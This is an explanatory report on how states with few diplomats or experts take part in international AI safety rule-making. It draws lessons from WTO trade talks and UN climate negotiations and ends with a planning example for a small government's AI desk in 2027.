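# How low-capacity states shape, or fail to shape, international AI safety rules

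## What a low-capacity state is and where AI safety rules are made

International AI safety rules are texts that governments use to try to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. They include treaties, summit declarations, technical standards and agreed testing methods. Many deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models. The bodies and meeting series that discuss or adopt such rules, here called forums, have multiplied since 2019, and many governments send very few people to them. A low-capacity state is one with too few trained officials or experts, or too little money, to follow and influence the negotiations that affect it.

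A low-capacity state often still has a seat where AI safety rules are made. Thin participation means formal membership or attendance without the people, knowledge or time to affect the outcome. It raises three questions about any rule that results. Does the text differ because some of the states it covers could not shape it? Is the rule legitimate, meaning that those states have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do? And can anyone enforce it in a country with no officials to apply it?

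There is some reason to think that who drafts the rules affects their content. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A text drafted by companies, academics and campaigners would probably have different priorities from one drafted by governments.

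### Capacity in a negotiation

Negotiating capacity is the ability to carry out a series of fairly routine tasks. A government has to notice a draft while it can still change, work out what it would mean at home, turn its position into treaty or standards language, find allies, and keep negotiating until the text is final. Later it has to apply the rules. Failing at one task wastes the work done on the others, as when an excellent legal analysis arrives too late to affect the text. Capacity also varies by subject. A government with an experienced trade team may have nobody who can read a model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

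A country's size is a poor guide to its capacity or its role in making AI safety rules. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, and El Salvador each supplied one of the two co-chairs of the 2026 Global Dialogue. Holding such a post shows only that a country has one very able diplomat, but Singapore, a city-state, has broader capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists two Singaporean governance frameworks, one specifically for generative AI, alongside the work of the United States and China.

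The opposite case, a large country with hardly anyone working on AI, is harder to document. There seems to be no published count of AI officials by country, so the evidence has to be indirect. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) names 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The list includes Lesotho, with a little over two million people, but not the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with more than 100 million. A strategy is weak evidence of people who can negotiate, because a government can have either without the other. Still, a country of 100 million people with two officials for all of digital diplomacy would be a low-capacity state in an AI negotiation, however much influence it had in other matters.

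Poverty is a better predictor than size, though a loose one. Rwanda is on the UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs), which are poor and vulnerable states, yet its president helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. The commission has roughly 44 members and brings together heads of state and government, UN agency heads and technology executives.

The term "Global South" is even less precise. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) contrasts India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates with Fiji and the Caribbean states. India can use its market and digital public infrastructure to be heard, and Brazil could use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Many small island developing states (SIDS), another UN-recognised group, rely on regulatory templates from regional organisations or from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture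 agency.

Cai and Guan break AI governance capacity into infrastructure, research, capital, skills, and institutions with regulatory power. They argue that signing an agreement means little unless a government can evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power. Their breakdown is a sensible measure of what a country can do with AI at home, but only skills and institutions directly affect a negotiation. A state with almost no AI industry that sends a good lawyer who has read the draft will get more of it changed than a state with data centres and start-ups that sends one overworked attaché.

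Thin participation also differs from choosing to attend at a low level. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue and took part at working level, though it could have sent more.

### How states decide, and on what kind of text

Most of these forums work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes when no state present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies the same test, so a government that could not staff the meeting is treated as accepting the result. In principle, consensus gives even the smallest delegation a veto. To use it, a state needs a delegate in the room who understands the clause, and a government that will stand behind a lone objection when larger states press it to give way.

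Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so poor and small states can win by numbers, but most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly also often adopts resolutions without a vote. On 26 August 2025 it did so with *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The leading example in AI is the 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU). *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (European Commission, 2025) reproduces the text, which obliges each party to adopt measures for identifying, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, and to report on part of its work within two years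 of joining. A party from outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for the conference of the parties, and together these obligations are a real burden for a ministry with three people.

The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. Much of what worries safety researchers about frontier models happens during that research. Duties under the convention vary with the severity and probability of harm. Differentiated obligations instead vary with a state's means, for example by giving poorer parties more time or making a duty conditional on help received.

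The convention also favors states that join early. It can enter into force with five ratifications, and the parties must then agree on their rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months. A state that joins in the fourth year may have to work under rules that a handful of others wrote.

Declarations are quicker to agree on and are not legally binding. Governments use them to announce shared intentions, and later texts tend to borrow their wording. The best known is the Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

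Technical standards specify how to measure, document or manage something. They are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a large buyer requires them, and then a small country's firms and ministries have to meet specifications they had no part in writing. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counted three AI standards from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Of the 117, 79 came from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and 29 from ISO and the IEC, two standards organisations that write AI standards through a joint committee.

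Other countries' domestic laws may affect a low-capacity state before international rules do. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", by which EU regulation spreads to other countries, and cite critics who fear that it will poorly fit developing countries' enforcement capacity and social norms. A government that copies the EU's AI Act also ties itself to a timetable it does not control. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. American decisions also have effects abroad. After the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, many signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants whom Tanner and colleagues summarise.

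### The forums as of December 2026

| Forum | Who may take part | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion; next session in New York, May 2027 | No |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions; states do not join | Annual evidence report | No |
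| AI summits, since Bletchley Park in 2023 | Governments and others that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union; the presidency invites guests | Declarations, including AI principles of 2019 | No |
| International network of AI testing institutes | A small group of governments with public testing bodies | Joint tests and shared methods | No |
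| ISO/IEC | One national member body per country in each organisation | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract requires them |
| Council of Europe convention | The states that negotiated it and the EU; others eligible later | Treaty | Yes, for parties, once in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Shanghai | 29 founding states; others at the stage set by its agreement | Founding treaty; guidelines planned | Treaty for its members; no binding AI safety duties announced |

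The Global Dialogue is the forum with the widest membership, but it is one of the weakest legally. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to help most by making other countries' rules compatible.

Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024): Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five are Latin American, but none is African or from South or Southeast Asia, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* quotes the Council as saying that any country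 may join later if it commits to comply, but countries that do so will join after the text is fixed.

The convention does not bind anyone yet, either. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* says that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Of the five Latin American states that were present for the drafting, only Uruguay has signed.

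China proposed WAICO in 2025, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry official said then that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Its 29 founders, including Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia, signed the agreement in July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026).

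### The 2024 count of absent states

In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed a year earlier, published a widely cited count of how many countries were party to seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Seven countries were party to all seven, 44 to one or two, and 118 to none.

The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
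- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022 to 2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a ministers' statement of the G7, the seven large industrial democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the text or, in the Council of Europe's case, taken part in the drafting group. Membership of the EU or the African Union alone did not count. Of 54 African states, 48 had joined nothing on the list, as had 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The same was true of one of 23 states in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

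The "seven out of seven" half of the statistic mostly reflects which initiatives were counted. One was a G7 statement, which only G7 countries could issue, so no other country could have scored seven. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on the sample. The advisory body excluded regional initiatives and UN texts, among them UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also did not include China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in that initiative's workshops, though no complete list is public.

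A state can be absent from the list without having low capacity. The slide version of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* notes that nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The count also treats a state that negotiated every line of a declaration the same as one that only signed it at the end. Signing a text that others negotiated is common in AI if *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is right that a few like-minded countries tend to launch an initiative and bring in others later, case by case.

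As of December 2026, the figure is out of date, because the sample ends in May 2024. Since then, all 193 UN members have had a seat at the Global Dialogue, WAICO's founding members have signed up, and 34 countries have joined the United States in a statement on AI and growth. A recount that included such initiatives would very likely find fewer countries left out entirely. But it would not show how many of the newcomers could change even a sentence of what they signed, which is now more useful for a low-capacity state to know.

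### Why trade and climate are the comparison

AI forums are too young to have much of a record on this, but trade and climate talks have one. The WTO has 166 members and the UN climate convention includes nearly every state, so delegations to both range from two people to hundreds. Both decide by consensus, in the climate talks partly because the parties never agreed on a voting rule. Both have met since 1995, long enough for researchers to count delegates, follow coalitions and check whether promised help arrived. They have also tried remedies, such as groups for least developed countries and small islands, subsidised legal advice, longer deadlines, and duties that apply only after a state has received help.

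Trade and climate talks teach more about how a small delegation fares in a large negotiation than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency may look like a closer match for AI, and *Architecture Without an Architect?*, by the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), includes it among the popular models for a global AI body.

The most serious limit of the comparison is probably that AI resources and decisions are so concentrated. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Cai and Guan put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Within those countries, Chesterman argues, a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about what to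 build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

Even a small economy has leverage in trade talks because it can open or close its market, and in climate talks because emissions come from everywhere and an agreement needs wide membership. A state with no frontier AI developer has less to withhold. If it refuses to sign a rule on frontier training, the training continues elsewhere, much as before. It keeps some leverage because it buys AI products, regulates AI use at home and votes in UN bodies. But some trade tactics work because every member has something to trade, and these need testing before anyone relies on them in AI. A rule about building frontier models would at least be easier for a low-capacity state to join, because the rule has to bind only a few firms and the state would not have to police them itself.

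Speed is the other difference. Chesterman describes climate change as a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement, on which states still struggle to act, and AI as a fast one with no such agreement. The UN panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. The Council of Europe convention opened for signature in September 2024. Over the 27 months from then to December 2026, while the treaty awaited its second ratification, that capacity would have doubled about four to seven times at the estimated pace.

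Trade rounds and climate talks have also outlasted the governments that began them. This slowness helps a small ministry in one way, because an official can spend ten years learning a subject that will still be under negotiation. Knowledge of what AI models can do goes out of date in months, so lessons from trade and climate about procedure, such as who drafts, who chairs and what silence counts as, should carry over to AI better than lessons about building expertise over time.

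## Covering the meetings with a small delegation

A government with a small delegation starts to lose influence as soon as two meetings overlap. At the 2014 UN climate conference, a researcher counted at least 17 official meetings in progress at once, excluding closed sessions, side events and press briefings. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025) cite this count in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* as one of several reasons why small teams struggle. The climate talks have a formal limit of two simultaneous meetings, but Klöck and Castro (2022) explain in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* that it exempts informal consultations. Governments later settled for trying to keep the number to six, although many countries have sent fewer than six people.

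Chairs also move difficult paragraphs into small closed groups, which delegates call "informal informals" or spin-offs, and often arrange them haphazardly. A delegate in another room may not hear about the group until it has finished. Sessions run late, and the final one in 2019 overran by more than 40 hours. A large delegation can work in shifts, but a team of two must either stay awake or stop following the talks. Some delegates from poorer countries leave before the end to catch a flight.

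Delegates have hundreds of pages to read before a conference and more during it. Someone who misses one session can catch up from the documents, but someone who misses many has no time to read them. Small delegations therefore tend to have more documents than they can read, and they also lack inside information.

Rich countries can put a whole team on one subject, such as climate finance. A delegate from a poor country often covers several subjects and has other work at home. *A study of LDC capacity at the UNFCCC* (Andrei, Tenzing and colleagues, 2016) covers the UN climate convention and draws on 32 interviews and survey responses from officials in 24 least developed countries. More than a quarter of respondents spent at most 25% of their working time on climate change. Some governments sent new people to each session, by rotation or as a reward, and the newcomers had to learn on the job.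 Where a country had nobody to cover a subject, its negotiating group's position sometimes automatically became the national position, even though other governments may have written most of it.

### How many delegates are enough

Klöck, Baatz and Wendler estimate that a state needs around 15 people to cover every relevant meeting, formal or informal, attend some side events, talk to the press and civil society, and give its delegates time to rest.

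Klöck and colleagues call 15 delegates a rough estimate, probably at the low end. In an earlier survey of negotiators from small island states, 41% said their country should send four or five delegates and 34.5% said six to ten. But five people cannot cover the parallel meetings. A negotiator from a least developed country put the minimum at ten, and observers had seen delegations of around 17 seriously stretched.

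They then went through the official participant lists for the eight climate conferences, known as COPs (Conferences of the Parties), from 2015 to 2023. The average delegation had 61 members, compared with six or seven in the late 1990s. Thirty-one parties averaged fewer than 15, and 105, more than half of all parties, had 15 or fewer at least once. Twelve countries missed at least one conference. By the 2023 conference in Dubai, only 16 delegations still had 15 or fewer members.

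The average of 61 is a poor benchmark for a small ministry, because a few very large delegations pull it up. At a typical conference, about 35 countries brought more than 100 people each. Not all of them were rich. The Democratic Republic of the Congo averaged 298 delegates, while Liechtenstein averaged five. Delegations also vary in size from year to year, and Rwanda's went from 11 people in 2017 to 191 in 2023. Across all countries, delegation size was more strongly correlated with population (a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match) than with income (0.38). Some of the smallest teams come from small, fairly rich states that could presumably afford to send more people.

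Attendance at the annual conferences also makes participation look better than it is. Between these conferences, negotiators hold technical sessions, usually in Bonn. Klöck and Castro examined 54 meetings of both kinds from 1995 to 2019, for 112 countries with no more than 11 million people, and tried to count only government delegates, excluding support staff. These countries sent an average of 12 people to the annual conferences and four to the technical sessions. On average, 27 of the 112 sent nobody to a technical session, compared with 13 for an annual conference. Attendance also drops for countries that are not among the smallest. Guinea, for example, registered 398 delegates in Paris in 2015 and two at the next session in Bonn. Attendance lists from the technical sessions are therefore a better first check of whether a state took part in writing a climate text.

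### Permanent missions in trade talks

WTO negotiators meet in Geneva all year, so a government's capacity there depends mainly on its mission, the permanent office where its diplomats work. In *Participation of the Developing Countries in the WTO*, Michalopoulos (1998) found that in mid-1997 more than half of the WTO's developing-country members took part little more than they had in the early 1980s. They had not added staff, although the rules had become far more complex.

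Michalopoulos advised developing countries to open adequately staffed Geneva missions or, if they could not, to pool their representation there. But he thought the main constraint was weak institutions at home. Hiring more diplomats would not solve that, because a report from Geneva that a clause is about to change is of little use if nobody in the capital can work out how the change would affect the country.

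According to the WTO, the total number of diplomatic staff that countries kept in Geneva grew more than fivefold from 1982 to 2012, and many more negotiators now come from developing countries. Despite this overall growth, some members may still have only one trade diplomat there, or none.

*Manoeuvring at the Margins*, by Jones, Deere-Birkbeck and Woods, examines the problem from the negotiators' side, using an online survey, interviews and country case studies. It finds that small states can improve their staff, their use of business and civil society, and their negotiating strategy. Even with these improvements, a state with a small market still has little to offer in exchange for what it wants.

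### Whether more delegates bring more influence

The statistical evidence that larger delegations win more is weak, although the disadvantages of a tiny team are easy to describe.

The effect of delegation size is hard to separate from that of other sources of power. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* (Kaya and Schofield, 2020) found that a country's resources and its stake in fossil-fuel emissions were important determinants of how many people it sent to the conferences from 1995 to 2015. Countries farther from the venue sent fewer people, and vulnerability to climate change had only a limited connection with delegation size. So a large delegation often belongs to a government that has money and a great deal to lose, and either could give it influence without the extra people.

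In 2012 Weiler published one of the few direct tests of bargaining success in the climate talks. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (Martinez, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that delegation size did not significantly predict success when Weiler left GDP out of the analysis. Richer countries send more people, so if wealth helps in bargaining, leaving out GDP should have made delegation size look more important than it is. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect, though one such result cannot show that size is useless.

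The headcounts are also unreliable. Participant lists include bodyguards, protocol staff, campaigners and company representatives, some from fossil-fuel firms. A minister's presence makes a delegation larger without necessarily adding a negotiator. Low-income countries' share of the 50 largest delegations rose from 8% in 2000–2014 to 22% in 2015–2018, but Martinez and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the newcomers were campaigners with government badges. They call the increase a "natural experiment" because, if larger delegations bring influence, poor countries should have gained some after 2015.

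Nobody seems to have completed that test, largely because influence is hard to measure. In *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations?*, Tarlea, Castro and colleagues built an index from speeches, written submissions, leadership posts and press briefings between 1995 and 2023. It should show who is active better than a list of registered delegates does. But it doesn't measure influence, since a country can speak at every session without changing the agreed text.

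Small teams have ways to compensate. Panke's 2012 article on small states is among the works that stress cooperation with like-minded countries. Klöck and Castro looked for three other methods in their participant lists:

- **Experience.** They counted how many earlier meetings the most senior quarter of each delegation had attended. The highest scores, from people who had been at almost every meeting since the start, belonged to delegations of only a handful.
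- **Continuity.** At the annual conferences, the smallest developing-country delegations had on average the highest share of members who had also attended the previous meeting.
- **Outside experts.** Least developed countries and small island states relied on them most, especially in delegations of around ten.

However, the data are noisy, and many very small delegations included few or no outside experts. Klöck and Castro plotted the patterns but did not run a regression, and they measured attendance rather than results. Small teams can also lose their experience easily. A two-person delegation can go from being among the most experienced in the room to among the least when its only senior negotiator changes jobs.

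On balance, the evidence fits a threshold better than a steady gain from each extra delegate. Going from one delegate to five lets a state attend meetings it was missing, while going from 50 to 100 probably adds mostly entourage. Martinez and colleagues similarly suggest that once a team is large enough to get through the night sessions, its quality may matter more than its size. This is fairly good news for a small ministry, since keeping one able official on the subject for six years is likely to cost less than sending ten people once.

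### The COP28 decision adopted without the islands

Delegates can also travel to a conference and still be absent when decisions are made. At COP28, in Dubai in December 2023, the main text was the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. *Summary of the 2023 Dubai Climate Change Conference* (Bansard, Allan and colleagues, 2023) records that negotiations in the second week went on largely behind the scenes. The presidency and the ministers it had appointed consulted parties bilaterally on drafts. The conference was due to close on Tuesday 12 December, but consultations continued into the early hours of Wednesday, and the remaining drafts appeared only that morning.

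According to Era Environnement's *A global deal adopted without the approval of small islands developing states*, about three minutes into the closing plenary the president put the stocktake to the room, heard no objection and declared it adopted. The negotiators for the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 39 countries, were still outside, coordinating their response to the text.

Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, the alliance's lead negotiator, told the president that "the small island developing states were not in the room". She then read the statement that the alliance had meant to give before adoption, which AOSIS's *COP28 Closing Plenary* (2023) reproduces. In it, the alliance objected that the text did not even invite countries to peak their emissions by 2025, that its clause on moving away from fossil fuels covered only energy systems, and that its language on subsidies was full of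 loopholes. The alliance had also repeatedly asked, without success, for one paragraph to be moved to the preamble. Delegates gave Rasmussen a standing ovation, according to the BBC's *Small island states 'weren't in room' when deal agreed*, but the decision stood.

The alliance was late because 39 governments needed time to agree on a response, and the people working on it were the ones who would have spoken in the plenary. Small delegations don't fully explain the delay, since few countries had tiny teams in Dubai and the Pacific islands had prepared for a year.

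The islands probably would not have blocked the text anyway. Rasmussen's statement welcomed many parts of it, and One CROP's *COP28 Summary Report* (2024), written by the Pacific's regional organisations for their island governments, called the overall outcome necessary and "good enough". But the islands lost the chance to ask for one more change while the president still needed their consent. A group can guard against this by keeping one person in the plenary hall at all times, with authority to request the floor and ask for a pause.

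### A worked example of sharing the meetings

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose a state has four delegates and 17 relevant meetings are running at once. Each delegate can sit in one meeting, so the state can cover at most

4 ÷ 17 = 23.5%, or about 24%.

A fifth delegate would raise a state's coverage by less than six percentage points. Suppose instead that five such states divide the meetings among themselves. Together they have 20 delegates for 17 meetings, but some delegates will be sleeping or comparing notes at any given time. If a quarter of them are, the other 15 can cover 15 of the 17 meetings, or 88%.

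Choosing which meetings to attend can help almost as much as sharing them with partners. If only five of the 17 meetings could affect the country, the original four delegates can attend four of them (80%) without any partners.

Pacific governments used both methods at COP28. They picked 13 themes and named one coordinator for each, except loss and damage (help for countries that climate change has already harmed), which had two. Fiji and Vanuatu each supplied four of the 14 coordinators, the Cook Islands and Papua New Guinea two each, and Samoa and Solomon Islands one each. The lead negotiators met every second day to update the wider group, and each theme had its own WhatsApp group. Before the conference, the regional organisations held nine online sessions on priority themes and wrote a technical brief on each of 13 subjects. One CROP also describes a single guide to the logistics and the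 negotiating process.

Sharing coverage with other states has drawbacks. As Klöck and colleagues point out, a group's position is a compromise and may differ from what a particular member wants. Reaching it also takes time that small delegations can't spare. A colleague from another country can take excellent notes and still miss a word that would cause problems under another member's law. It therefore makes sense for states to share coverage of most meetings, while each keeps its own delegate on the one or two clauses that would affect it most.

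### A three-person AI desk in 2027

AI forums do not yet hold anywhere near 17 official meetings in parallel. The timetable for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, put two thematic sessions in the same afternoon slot (eTrade for all, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), so two delegates could have followed both. The estimate of 15 delegates should not carry over to AI, and nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent. Parallel meetings are less likely to leave an AI desk short of people than the number of separate forums, each with its own papers, host and preparatory talks.

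The two main meetings scheduled for 2027 are the second UN Dialogue and the Geneva AI Summit. The Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The summit follows on 21 and 22 June. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also announces Road to Geneva, a series of earlier events and consultations open to governments.

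The summit overlaps with AI for Good, an annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs from 21 to 25 June at the same exhibition centre. The listing for the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* mentions a third event, PAIRS, alongside them. Three officials could attend one event each, but sending two is probably better, because the third could then stay at the ministry to approve any change of position.

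A small delegation has to get the dates of G20 meetings from the presidency and those of standards meetings from the committees concerned. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a single set of global AI principles and standards. Most low-capacity states have no seat of their own in the G20.

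A desk of three will have to skip most of what it could attend. It can usually leave a meeting out if one of these is true:

- Nobody will draft, negotiate or adopt a text there.
- Other governments have already settled the wording, and the chance to change it came earlier.
- The likely text would not affect any law, budget or purchase at home.
- The desk only needs to know what happened, and a livestream or a partner's notes would tell it.

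A state that may want to object to a decision made by consensus needs someone in the room, even if the rest of the agenda looks dull.

One possible plan, again an illustration, assumes that the state has missions in New York and Geneva:

| 2027 | Meeting | What the desk does | Officials travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before June | Road to Geneva consultations | One official proposes wording; the Geneva mission attends | 0 |
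| 3–4 May | UN Global Dialogue, New York | The UN mission attends with a short brief; one official follows from home | 0 |
| 21–22 June | Geneva AI Summit | Two officials attend; one stays in the main hall for any adoption | 2 |
| 21–25 June | AI for Good, Geneva | One of the two stays on if a relevant standards session is scheduled | 0 extra |
| Dates from the UK presidency | G20 | Written comments through the African Union or an invited neighbour | 0 |
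| Dates from each committee | Standards meetings | Written comments on one draft that matters at home | 0 |

The Dialogue has the widest membership of any AI forum, but a desk official should travel to it only if the state has a particular job to do there, such as chairing a session. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, the UN (2026) arranged to livestream sessions of the first one, and the mission's diplomat can deliver a statement as well as a visitor can. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which provides one of the two co-chairs for 2027, will need a different plan.

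The consultations before the Geneva summit deserve more time than their low profile suggests. If governments settle a declaration before their leaders arrive, an official who sends two good sentences in March may achieve more than a delegation of five in June. A mission diplomat who normally covers trade can attend if the desk sends a short brief. Delegations from ITU member states took part in AI for Good free of charge in 2026, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), so tickets should not be the obstacle. Flights and hotels still cost money, unless a travel fund pays for them.

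The desk would also benefit from keeping the same lead official for the whole year and having a second follow the files closely. The lead will learn how each host circulates drafts and whom to call when a draft changes. Some weeks should stay free for meetings that don't have dates yet. In September 2026, Japan's prime minister announced that the country intends to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity", but gave no date.

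## Getting an issue onto the agenda and spotting when others control it

A government can cover its meetings well and still spend the year responding to other countries' agenda items. To get its own problem discussed, it can submit a formal proposal, serve as chair, host a meeting, make a moral or scientific case that others find hard to ignore, or ask an ally to add a paragraph to a draft.

### Five routes and what they cost

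| Route | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | Someone who can draft in the forum's language, then an official to follow the item, often for years | Larger members accept the item and merge it into a broader one |
| Chair or co-chair post | A senior diplomat for most of a year, with support staff | The chair has to look neutral, so the country loses its best advocate |
| Hosting | Venue, security and months of work in the leader's office | Attention ends when the guests leave |
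| Moral or scientific framing | Little money, but a leader's time and evidence that survives checking | Sympathetic speeches and an unchanged text |
| An ally's draft | A few meetings and one good paragraph | The ally controls the wording and can trade it away |

A three-person desk is probably better off using an ally's draft for most of the clauses it cares about. A country's own proposal makes sense only if the issue matters enough to keep an official working on it for years.

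The choice also depends on the forum. Any WTO member can submit a proposal, and any UN member can put a draft resolution before the General Assembly. The AI summits have no such procedure, because each host sets its own programme. The UN Global Dialogue discusses AI governance without negotiating a text. Hosting and chairing therefore matter more in AI than in trade. The co-chairs' summary is the closest thing the Dialogue has to an outcome, and whoever writes it decides which statements to include.

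### The cotton initiative of 2003

In the spring of 2003, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked the WTO to act on cotton subsidies. Farmers in the four countries grow cotton cheaply and depend on exporting it, but subsidies in the United States, the European Union and China encouraged extra production there and lowered the world price. The four governments proposed that WTO members phase out all cotton subsidies over three years and that the least developed producers receive compensation for their losses until then.

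The four countries combined their formal proposal with personal lobbying and outside help. Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, travelled to Geneva in June to present the case himself, which heads of state rarely do in a WTO committee. He said the four countries wanted fair rules, not charity. WTO members had promised in 2001 that the new trade round would serve development, so an outright refusal would have been awkward. The campaign group Oxfam had already publicised the subsidies, and a Geneva non-profit, the IDEAS Centre, helped the governments prepare. By September, cotton had its own item on the agenda of the ministerial conference in Cancún, and the WTO's Director-General personally took charge of the consultations on it.

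Near the end, the conference chair circulated a draft that left out both the phase-out and the compensation. It grouped cotton with textiles, clothing and man-made fibres, and included a request that the Director-General talk to development agencies about helping cotton-dependent economies diversify. The conference collapsed the next day, mainly because of disagreements on other subjects.

Members moved cotton into the general farm talks in 2004, promising to treat it "ambitiously, expeditiously and specifically", and set up a sub-committee for it. In Hong Kong in 2005, rich members agreed to end cotton export subsidies in 2006. They also agreed to cut domestic cotton subsidies faster and more deeply than other farm subsidies, but that promise depended on finishing the trade round, which never happened. A 2015 decision in Nairobi covered export subsidies and market access but required no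 cuts in domestic subsidies, where most of the money goes. The United States removed cotton from its main crop support programmes in 2014 and put it back, as "seed cotton", in 2018.

Brazil gained more by challenging the same subsidies at the WTO. It opened a dispute against the United States in 2002, won, and obtained the right to retaliate against American trade. The United States repealed one subsidy scheme in 2006, later agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and paid another $300 million in 2014 to settle the case. Benin and Chad joined the dispute as third parties, but retaliation by either would hardly have hurt the United States.

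The four countries got their issue onto the agenda in about five months, but more than 20 years later they have not obtained the main thing they asked for. Getting onto an agenda depends largely on procedure, publicity and good timing, while the outcome depends on what the other side would lose by refusing.

The same thing could easily happen in AI. Suppose a group of small states asks developers to test each frontier model in the group's languages before release. The developers' home governments could welcome the item, refer it to a training programme and leave release decisions unchanged. No AI forum has a court that can authorise retaliation, so Brazil's method isn't available. A delegate can often see an item losing its substance, because the changes resemble those at Cancún: a separate item becomes part of a broad one, an offer of aid replaces a duty on the larger states, or a date is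 removed.

### How a few participants take control

Agenda capture occurs when a few states, firms or officials control what is discussed, in what order and in whose words. It doesn't require bad intentions. An organisation with 166 members cannot draft text in plenary, so a smaller group has to do it, and all the other members depend on that group.

At the WTO, the smaller group meets in the "Green Room". The name comes from a conference room in Geneva and now covers any closed meeting to which the Director-General or a conference chair invites roughly 20 to 40 delegations. In Seattle in 1999, African ministers protested that the organisers had excluded them from issues vital to their countries, and warned that they could not join a consensus on those terms. The conference collapsed, and organisers have since usually invited coordinators of the African, LDC and other groups to these meetings,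 which is an improvement.

But the core group can shrink again. In July 2008, ministers from seven members (the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China) did much of the bargaining in Geneva. Positions came close on 18 of the 20 topics on the Director-General's list, but the talks failed on the 19th, a safeguard against surges in farm imports. They ended before ministers had negotiated on cotton, which had been on the agenda for five years.

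Small meetings become a problem when nobody publishes the list of invitees, when other members get a finished text with little time to read it, or when the chair warns that any change would upset a delicate balance. It helps if a delegation asks in advance, in writing, who will speak for its group there and when that person will report back.

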